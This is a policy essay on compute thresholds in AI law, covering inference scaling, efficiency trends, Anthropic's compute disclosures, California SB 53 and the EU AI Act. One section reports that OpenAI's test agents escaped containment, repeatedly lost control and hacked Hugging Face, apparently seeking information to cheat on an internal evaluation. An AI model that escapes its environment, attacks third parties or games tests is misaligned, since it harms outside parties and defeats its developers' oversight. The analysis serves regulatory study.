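The philosopher Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that inference compute threatens training-compute thresholds because, with enough of it, a model below the line might perform as well as those above it. Ord reproduces results from the ARC Prize, a visual puzzle contest, in which scores kept rising over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. But many methods reach a plateau. A model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times its usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it, and getting past the plateau takes researchers a lot of work. Making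 many attempts also helps only if someone can recognise a good one, which is easy when the output is a program that has to run but hard when it is a new pathogen.

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) listed four ways to get frontier capabilities from a model below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model into a larger one, and using inference heavily, the only one that requires no further training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of threshold laws, found none that attaches a duty to inference.

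Adding inference to the training total wouldn't solve this, because the total would then mostly measure how much a model is used. If the 100-billion-parameter model gave a billion short answers a day, it would use 2 × 10^23 operations daily and pass 10^25 in 50 days without becoming any more capable. Counting inference per task would come closer to measuring ability, but the count would depend on how each customer uses the model, which the developer doesn't know before release. Ord suggests that a law might keep its threshold for pre-training and add a lower one for systems that use a great deal of inference.

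Tools can also make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, lets a language model read files, run programs and correct its own mistakes, which makes it far better at programming than the same model in a chat window.

### Sixfold a year

Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Measuring this algorithmic efficiency requires a scale on which models from different years can be compared, and most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a scale from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

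score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several of the same tests, a computer can find the values that best fit all the scores, and so compare two models that never took the same test.

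Ho and colleagues put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. If this continues, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take

10^26 / 6^3 = 10^26 / 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP

three years from now. That is less than a twentieth of the European threshold. At the chip prices Jack Clark assumed in 2024, the training run would cost about $320,000. The same capability would fall below 10^25 after only 15 months or so.

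The result is very sensitive to the rate. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the capability would still take 3.7 × 10^24 operations after three years, compared with 10^23 if it falls tenfold a year. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* notes that eighteen months after GPT-4's release in March 2023, some models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks, which allows a rough check. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10^25 operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23, which is 28 times less. A sixfold annual fall would give a reduction of about 15 times over those eighteen months. But small models often do better on well-known benchmarks than in practical use, so 28 probably overstates the reduction.

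The calculation also assumes that capability is a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. Anthropic's models did better than their overall capability predicted on a test of repairing software and worse on one that used images, while some of Google's showed the reverse. Efficiency could likewise improve at different rates for different skills. Reasoning training has greatly reduced the compute needed to learn mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. Practical knowledge of how to grow a virus is harder to check, and a small model has less room to store obscure facts. A regulator worried about biological weapons can't safely use a rate of improvement estimated largely from other subjects.

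Some improvements also work only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves only 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If part of the sixfold gain comes from such improvements, the gain will shrink in smaller runs, and a developer would need more than 4.6 × 10^23 operations to match today's model. The sixfold example probably exaggerates how quickly the compute requirement falls for small developers without a stronger model to learn from.

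Progress is also not steady. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in its capability index nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Larger training runs may explain some of this acceleration. Still, a legislature that had scheduled changes to its threshold in 2025 would have had little warning of it.

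### Anthropic's figures for 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the 2020 study of scaling laws at OpenAI, disclosed facts about Anthropic's models that weaken the case for using compute as a filter. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Kaplan's remark that many used "considerably less" and reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

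In 2024 Transformer defended compute thresholds partly because the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, some of which were at the frontier. Europe's threshold of 10^25 might still have caught them, since a model can use considerably less than 10^26 and still exceed 10^25. Kaplan's statement also undercuts David Sacks's claim that the leading models take about 10^27 operations, at least for most Claude models.

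Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26 operations. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov noted that Kaplan said "most", which leaves room for Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, the company's most capable models, to be exceptions. Nesov supposed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods made training three times as efficient. A developer could then reproduce the model with 10^26 operations. The largest models would remain above the threshold, while slightly later ones with the same abilities would be at or below it.

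The overestimates matter too, because outsiders are supposed to be able to check compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the jurisdictions it examined all rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to verify them. Outside analysts can estimate a model's compute from its size, price and speed, but their estimates for Claude were usually wrong, and the public learned this only because Anthropic chose to publish.

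Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, the prediction error that remains after the long first training run. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in data and algorithms, which would be a clear advantage in a trigger, but it does not reflect reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The test set-ups differed, so small gaps mean little, but the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is consistent with the other evidence on reasoning training.

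Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an earlier example of a frontier model below 10^26 operations. Anthropic said in early 2025 that the model was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that it expected future models to be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). By Kaplan's account, most of those released in 2026 were still below 10^26.

### From capability to harm

The second link is harder to test, because nobody can run an experiment that releases dangerous models and measures the harm. Cohere contrasts compute with thresholds that work well elsewhere, such as the birth weight below which doctors give a baby extra care. Doctors know how the risk changes with weight from records of millions of births, but regulators have no comparable records for AI catastrophes.

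Harm also depends on much besides capability. A model's training data affects which subjects it knows, its safety training affects which requests it refuses, and its developer decides who can use it. Suppose two models were trained with the same amount of compute and score equally on a biology exam. One developer offers its model through a monitored service that blocks questions about pathogens. The other publishes its model's parameters, which makes that model more dangerous because anyone can retrain it to answer those questions.

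For the severe harms that thresholds are aimed at, low capability in the relevant subject is good evidence that a model is safe, while high capability is only a reason to look more closely. A model that can't find software flaws can't give an attacker a new one, whatever its safeguards, but a model that can find them may or may not end up helping attackers. This link between capability and danger is strong enough for a threshold that only selects models for scrutiny. Low capability isn't good evidence of safety for harms that require little skill, such as a popular chatbot giving bad medical advice, but legislators didn't choose compute thresholds to deal with those.

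The main weakness of a compute threshold is that regulators have to infer from low training compute that a model lacks dangerous abilities. Distillation, reasoning training, inference compute and better algorithms all make that inference less reliable, as does narrow training. Biden's order set a lower threshold for biological models, but the EU act has no equivalent.

### Missed dangers and needless examinations

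*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent inspections of AI companies, distinguishes two errors that any threshold produces. False positives are systems or companies that face more scrutiny than their risk justifies, and false negatives are those that face less.

False positives become more common as large training runs become ordinary. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26, with the numbers rising faster each year. Not all of these would be false positives. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2028 would be as capable as one trained with almost 8,000 times as much compute in 2023. A model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous even if many others can do the same. Models over the threshold are false positives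 only if tests on similar models have already shown little danger.

Defenders of thresholds accept both errors. Pistillo and Villalobos call compute thresholds a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to pre-select potentially dangerous models. Heim and Koessler conclude that thresholds are imperfect, need updating and are one tool among many, to be supplemented with capability tests. They want more research on effective compute, which would adjust for better algorithms. Epoch AI described what a compute count leaves out, but still thought that frontier capabilities would probably keep appearing first in the models trained with the most compute, and that regulators could use training compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny.

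This reply is convincing about false positives, because a threshold can be useful even if most of the models it captures are harmless. In a hypothetical year, developers release 1,000 models, of which ten could contribute to a catastrophe and 50 are above the threshold. If nine of the ten dangerous models are among those 50, regulators examine 41 harmless models to find nine dangerous ones. At an assumed $1 million per examination, examining the harmless models costs $41 million, which is cheap if the screening prevents even one disaster.

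False negatives weaken a threshold much more than false positives do. Suppose five of the ten dangerous models are below the threshold. A model above it is then still about 19 times as likely to be dangerous as one below, so compute remains informative. Compute would stop being informative only if about 95% of the dangerous models were below the threshold, the same share as for all models. But even in this example, five dangerous models go unexamined, and one could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

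A better test is whether examining the models below the threshold would be worth the cost. Let B be the number of models below it, c the cost of examining one, D the total number of dangerous models, and L the average loss that finding a dangerous model would prevent. Examining all the models below the threshold pays off once the share of dangerous models it misses exceeds

m = Bc / (DL).

If there are 950 models below the threshold, each examination costs $1 million, and there are ten dangerous models that would each cause a preventable loss of $1 billion, m is 9.5%. If the loss is $10 billion each, m is just under 1%. The inputs are invented, but they illustrate that for catastrophic harms, a filter that catches nine dangerous models out of ten may not be good enough, even though it would be excellent for most purposes.

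If the dangerous models that a threshold misses are just below it, a regulator can lower it a little and catch them, along with a few dozen harmless ones. But if the missed models are far below it, as distilled models and narrow biology models can be, no new threshold will separate them from the harmless majority. Epoch AI similarly argues that periodic updates could deal with better pre-training algorithms, but probably not with changes in how developers use compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours compute thresholds, also points out that giving officials the power to revise a threshold doesn't tell them how to choose a new one.

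Nobody knows what share of dangerous models the threshold misses, because regulators don't routinely examine the models below it. Testing a random sample would be slow. If five of 950 models below the threshold were dangerous, a regulator would have to test about 430 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Regulators could narrow the search by using cheap automated benchmarks to identify models below the threshold that perform like those above it, unless developers gamed the tests.

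## California's threshold and the July 2026 escapes

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California's frontier AI law, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's order, was in force at the time, but it did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The official record suggests that this was because of another clause in the law, not because the models were trained with too few operations to meet the threshold.

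### The law that brought back 10^26

Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, eight months after President Trump revoked the federal order. The act took effect in January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks.

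The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would therefore become a frontier model if reinforcement learning added another 1.8 × 10^25. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, whereas the EU counts most of the compute used to generate it.

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute. So the law applies to a company from the start of a large run. It probably doesn't apply to a small firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model, because the firm has not used 10^26 operations itself.

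Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and publish basic facts about each new frontier model it releases. Only a "large frontier developer" has to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Legislators wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that such companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

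They also expected the definitions to become outdated. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department can only advise the legislature, whereas the European Commission can amend its threshold itself.

The department has to consider similar thresholds in federal and international rules, and comments from industry, academics and others. It also has to consider how early and how simply a developer can tell that it is covered, and whether outsiders can check. Heim and Koessler rated compute highly on much the same grounds, so these criteria favour keeping an operation count. But the definition is also supposed to cover models at the frontier. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26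 operations to train, which suggests that the definition already misses some frontier models. The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, before that disclosure and the attack on Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and other machine-learning software. On July 16 it disclosed that AI agents acting on their own had attacked its computers, and within days OpenAI acknowledged that its models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). The models were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards.

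A lawsuit by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gives a more detailed official account. Bonta announced it in mid-November in his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents (running instances of the models that acted on their own). It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards it builds into its released models, and that in the preceding weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

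Bonta's office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of the complaint consists of allegations that OpenAI can contest, but this figure comes from the company, if the office reports it accurately.

### Why OpenAI had no duty to report

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's report that the attack fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. Neither description specifies which condition the attack failed to meet. The models might have had too little training compute, the law might have exempted them because OpenAI had not released them, or the attack might not have been the kind of incident that developers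 must report.

Low training compute is hard to rule out as the reason, because OpenAI does not appear to have published the models' operation counts. SB 53 requires reports only about frontier models and encourages them about other foundation models. A developer would therefore have no duty to report on a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if it had trained other models above the threshold. But no official appears to have cited low compute as the reason. In February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, the company told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it complied. This suggests that OpenAI considers itself a covered developer, though a company could also claim to comply with a law that required nothing of it.

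California's law does not appear to exempt unreleased models, although Constantin presents OpenAI's later request as an attempt to extend it to models still in training. A developer must report a critical safety incident that involves any of its frontier models, whether or not it has released the model. It also has to state in the report whether the incident was associated with internal use, which would make little sense if such incidents were exempt. A separate duty, to publish a transparency report, does depend on release.

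A model that escapes partway through training is harder to classify. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model that escaped after the first 6 × 10^25 operations of a much larger run might not yet qualify. Its developer would already be a frontier developer, because that definition includes the compute a developer intends to use.

The incident definition is a much clearer obstacle. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

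| Kind of incident | What makes it reportable | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | No reported injuries |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in one incident | No reported harm on this scale |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injuries |
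| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

OpenAI lost control of its models, but under SB 53 a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. On the most natural reading, a cyberattack that did $900 million of damage without injuring anyone would also fall below the law's threshold for catastrophic harm.

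A lawyer could argue that the attack met the deception clause. In September, Newsom said that AI agents in the recent incidents had worked "to defeat security protocols that AI companies had put in place". The exception for tests might not help OpenAI, because OpenAI was testing its models' skill at hacking rather than their willingness to deceive. But the clause requires "deceptive techniques" directed at the developer, and a model can get through a barrier without deceiving anyone. The incident must also show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased, which could easily be disputed.

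The best official evidence of how SB 53 applies to the escapes is *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Newsom signed on September 18, 2026. He told state agencies to study whether companies should also have to report other losses of control, including the "recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". He seems to have assumed that the law's definition of a reportable incident didn't cover these, since he would otherwise have had little reason to ask. He also seems to have assumed that the law covered the companies, because he called them "large frontier developers", a term SB 53 applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations. The order doesn't mention the compute used for any particular model, so it is better evidence about the incident definition than about whether the models exceeded the threshold.

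OpenAI also disclosed the attack to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable under the EU act but that future incidents may not be. The EU has a lower compute threshold than California, but it also defines incidents differently, so any duty to report the attack there can't be attributed to the threshold alone.

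The caption of Bonta's complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The omission is only weak evidence that SB 53 didn't cover the attack, because the state can use its unfair-competition law to pursue breaches of other statutes. Both cited laws apply to businesses regardless of how much compute they use. If the case goes to trial, a court may have to decide, without a technical standard to consult, which precautions OpenAI owed the public.

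### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on August 21, 2026, it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted developers to be required to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

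The proposed description of a serious incident closely fits the attack on Hugging Face, and it doesn't require anyone to be hurt or a billion-dollar loss. OpenAI's request therefore concerned both which events the law covers and the stage at which it applies to a model.

Monitoring also helps developers notice escapes, which a broader definition of an incident would not do. SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that doesn't notice an escape therefore has no deadline to report it. Constantin reports that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the Hugging Face attack.

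Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an expert's view that OpenAI's request for new rules might help the company keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. OpenAI said its new safeguards had taken "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research, and smaller companies might find such work and delays harder to absorb. David Sacks raised a similar objection to Anthropic's proposal, and the answer again depends on who would have the duty. If it applied only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, most startups would be exempt because they could not afford such a training run.

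### The November report

Newsom's September order went well beyond the incident definition. It gave California's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to study whether large frontier developers should:

- host independent verification organisations in their laboratories for periodic audits;
- have their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified;
- build a "kill switch" into frontier models and have its effectiveness checked regularly.

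Earlier that month, Newsom had signed SB 813, which creates a system for certifying these verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The agency has until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria for verification organisations, so none could be certified in time to inspect the models of 2026.

The state released the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. Its advisers were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Newsom's office summarised the recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include broader incident reporting and verified plans for shutting models down. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which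 an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

None of the recommendations in that summary would change the 10^26 threshold, which the Department of Technology reviews each year. But the most ambitious one could make the threshold much less important. Under it, the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.

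Taken literally, "all" would include a startup whose largest model took 10^22 operations to train. The September order had concerned only large frontier developers. Legislators may well restore a threshold to protect small companies, as they did in SB 53, but it would then determine who has to meet a standard, which is a heavier consequence than having to file a report.

In September, Newsom asked about checking companies' documents against standards that a verification organisation considered adequate. The November recommendation would instead have the state set the baseline. California's government has thus accepted the need for a safety standard, but the recommendation doesn't specify what a model would have to do to pass, or how small the chance of a serious failure would have to be.

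Only the legislature can turn the proposals into law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### What a better trigger could have done

Under SB 53, a developer has to report an event only if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations and the event meets the law's definition of an incident. The attack on Hugging Face probably did not meet that definition, regardless of how much compute OpenAI had used, so neither lowering the threshold to 10^25 nor replacing it with a capability test would have created a duty to report. The case is therefore poor evidence against training compute as a proxy for danger. If the models later turn out to have been below 10^26, both the threshold and the incident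 definition will have been at fault.

The narrow definition of an incident is a serious fault, judged by the law's own aims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before governments commit to stronger policies. It urges California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Because an incident generally doesn't count until it causes injuries or a billion-dollar loss, much of that information arrives too late. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information each year about the critical incidents it has reviewed, and most of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control could be missing from it. The Department of Technology's review does not fix this, because it covers the definitions of models and developers but not the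 definition of an incident.

With a broader definition, OpenAI would have had to report the attack within 15 days of discovering it, which would have been too late to prevent it. Both companies made the attack public within days, so the state would hardly have needed the report to learn that it had happened. Reporting would have been more useful for the less well-known incidents, about which Bonta's office says OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information.

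A safety standard might have prevented the attack, but the case can't show whether one would have worked, because California had no such standard for OpenAI. Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws, and broke its own internal policies. If so, engineers may already have known which precautions to take, and a rule requiring developers to isolate dangerous models during tests might have been enough. If the models had escaped despite every known precaution, OpenAI would have lacked the kind of method that Russell said was missing in 2019. A red line against breaking into other people's computers would have prohibited the attack in either case, but OpenAI would still have needed a way to show beforehand that its models would not cross it.

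## What a model must do once it crosses the line

SB 53's duty to report incidents applies only after something has gone wrong. Most of the duties triggered by a compute threshold apply earlier, while a developer is training a model or deciding whether to release it. The laws differ in what the developer has to do, who decides how much risk is acceptable, who checks, and whether any result would stop the release.

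### Red-team results for the US government

Biden's order required developers to send the government the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find flaws, such as harmful outputs or ways to misuse it. Developers also had to describe what they had done "to meet safety objectives", such as changes that improved the model's results on those tests. The order doesn't define those objectives.

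The tests were supposed to follow guidance from NIST. The order gave the agency until late July 2024 to write procedures for red-teaming and to start work on benchmarks for harmful abilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Department of Energy had the same deadline to plan tools for testing whether a model's output could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological threats. NIST published draft guidance on managing misuse of these models in July 2024 and a revised draft in January 2025, but had not finished the guidance when President Trump revoked the order.

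Until the guidance was ready, developers had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects:

- how much the model helps non-state groups develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- whether it can find and exploit software flaws;
- whether it can use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it could copy itself or spread.

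On a literal reading, a company that had run no such tests had no results to send. This gave developers a reason not to run them, which is the weakness Ball and Ramakrishnan see in capability triggers. The order also set no limit on risk, and its reporting section gave officials no power to block a release.

### Four duties in the EU act

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of models with systemic risk to do four things:

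- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible remedies;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an "adequate" level of cybersecurity.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, describes these duties as broadly worded and lacking detail on how to comply. The first duty, on testing, refers to standardised methods, but researchers had agreed on few methods for testing dangerous abilities when legislators wrote it. The second, on reducing risks, is the most important for safety, but the article doesn't specify how far a provider has to reduce a risk.

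Codes of practice and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the details. A provider can rely on a code of practice until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that meets such a standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. No such standard appears to exist yet for Article 55. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

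Unlike the US order, the EU AI Act also lets officials take a model off the market. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It may also ask the provider to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office can first hold talks with the provider, and the Commission can make any resulting commitments binding. The article doesn't define a level of risk that makes a recall necessary, so the Commission would have to decide case by case.

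The European Commission can learn of problems from a provider's customers as well as from its own inquiries. Its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how companies that build products on someone else's model can complain if they think the model's provider has broken the rules. These companies use the model every day and may notice poor documentation or an unreported incident before officials do, but they are less likely to discover that a provider's risk assessment was too optimistic.

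### Limits that providers set for themselves

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) specifies much of what Article 55 leaves open. Independent experts drafted it, and the chairs of their working groups included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The code is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls it the default and simplest way to demonstrate compliance.

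The code's safety and security chapter adds a step that the act lacks. As the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, companies that sign the code make "go/no-go decisions" about developing, releasing and using a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. A provider identifies the risks, estimates how large they are for that model, and compares the estimates with its own acceptance criteria. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider has to reduce it before going ahead.

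According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the criteria consist of risk tiers that must be measurable, based on the model's capabilities, and defined before the provider makes its decision. The provider chooses how much risk to accept, but can't relax its limit after seeing a disappointing test result. It can still choose a lax limit at the start, so two providers with identical models could reach opposite decisions without either of them breaking the code.

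METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used a draft of the code to write a template showing what such criteria might look like. A model falls in the sample "unacceptable" tier for cyber offence if it can carry out attacks of a certain sophistication on its own. METR suggests that developers base their tiers on test results, how an attacker might use the model, and the likely scale and probability of harm, with a safety margin for uncertainty. It notes that the code doesn't prescribe the sample wording and that developers can change it.

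In METR's template, an unacceptable risk is one that would be unacceptable "without adequate safety and security measures". A model that reaches this tier can therefore still go on sale if the provider also judges its safeguards to be good enough. The law firm BCLP lists examples of safeguards from the code, such as filtering the training data, changing the model's behaviour, and giving only a few users access at first.

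The provider sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks before putting it on the market, but doesn't have to wait for approval. The code also requires outside evaluators to test the model, unless it is similar to one already considered safe enough or the provider can't find suitable experts. According to CSIS, companies objected that outside testing went beyond what the act requires, while Bengio insisted that they shouldn't "grade their own homework". The similarity exception still leaves some of the assessment to companies, since they judge whether two models are similar.

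### Reasonable care in California's vetoed bill

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (SB 1047, 2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed that year, would have given developers less discretion. It would have required them to take "reasonable care" to prevent their models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or something comparably grave.

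Before training, a developer would have had to secure the model, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior officer would have signed an annual statement for the attorney general.

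The bill also prohibited releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. This also applied to the company's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Following the protocol would not have been a complete defence, because a developer could fully follow a weak protocol and still fail to take reasonable care.

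Courts would have had to decide what was reasonable. US courts sometimes explain the idea with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which it is negligent to omit a precaution if

B < PL,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Suppose a $20 million safeguard would prevent a catastrophe costing $100 billion. If the probability of that catastrophe is one in 100,000, PL is $1 million and the developer can reasonably skip the safeguard. If it is one in 1,000, PL is $100 million and skipping the safeguard is negligent. SB 1047 didn't adopt this formula, but a court applying the bill would have faced the same difficulty, because nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of 100.

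A court could still have used evidence other than a probability, such as whether competitors took a precaution the developer left out. Such evidence would have worked better for obvious carelessness than for a new danger the whole industry had overlooked.

### Published frameworks in California

SB 53 replaced the duty of care with a duty to publish. The enacted text, in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they approach ten subjects. These include:

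- the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the safeguards they apply as a result;
- their use of outside testers;
- the security of unreleased models;
- risks from using models inside the company.

When they release a new frontier model, they also have to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

The law "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators just before the final votes. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company that doesn't use outside testers could apparently satisfy the clause about them by saying so.

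The framework becomes binding once the company publishes it. A developer that promises to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, then releases the model without testing it, breaks the law. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Because these rules punish companies for breaking their promises, a cautious company that promises a lot takes on more legal risk than one that promises little.

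Publication may still improve companies' behaviour, because employees, customers and journalists can compare one framework with another. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, cited by CSIS, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks. Under SB 53, a large developer that doesn't test has to disclose this or risk misleading the public.

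Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. To answer opponents, legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, among other changes listed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, which probably explains why OpenAI didn't have to report the attack on Hugging Face.

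### New York's deleted clause

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025). The bill prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

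Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, who adopted them in March 2026. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer bans deployment. It requires a framework much like California's, but developers must describe their approach "in detail", and the maximum fines are $1 million and $3 million.

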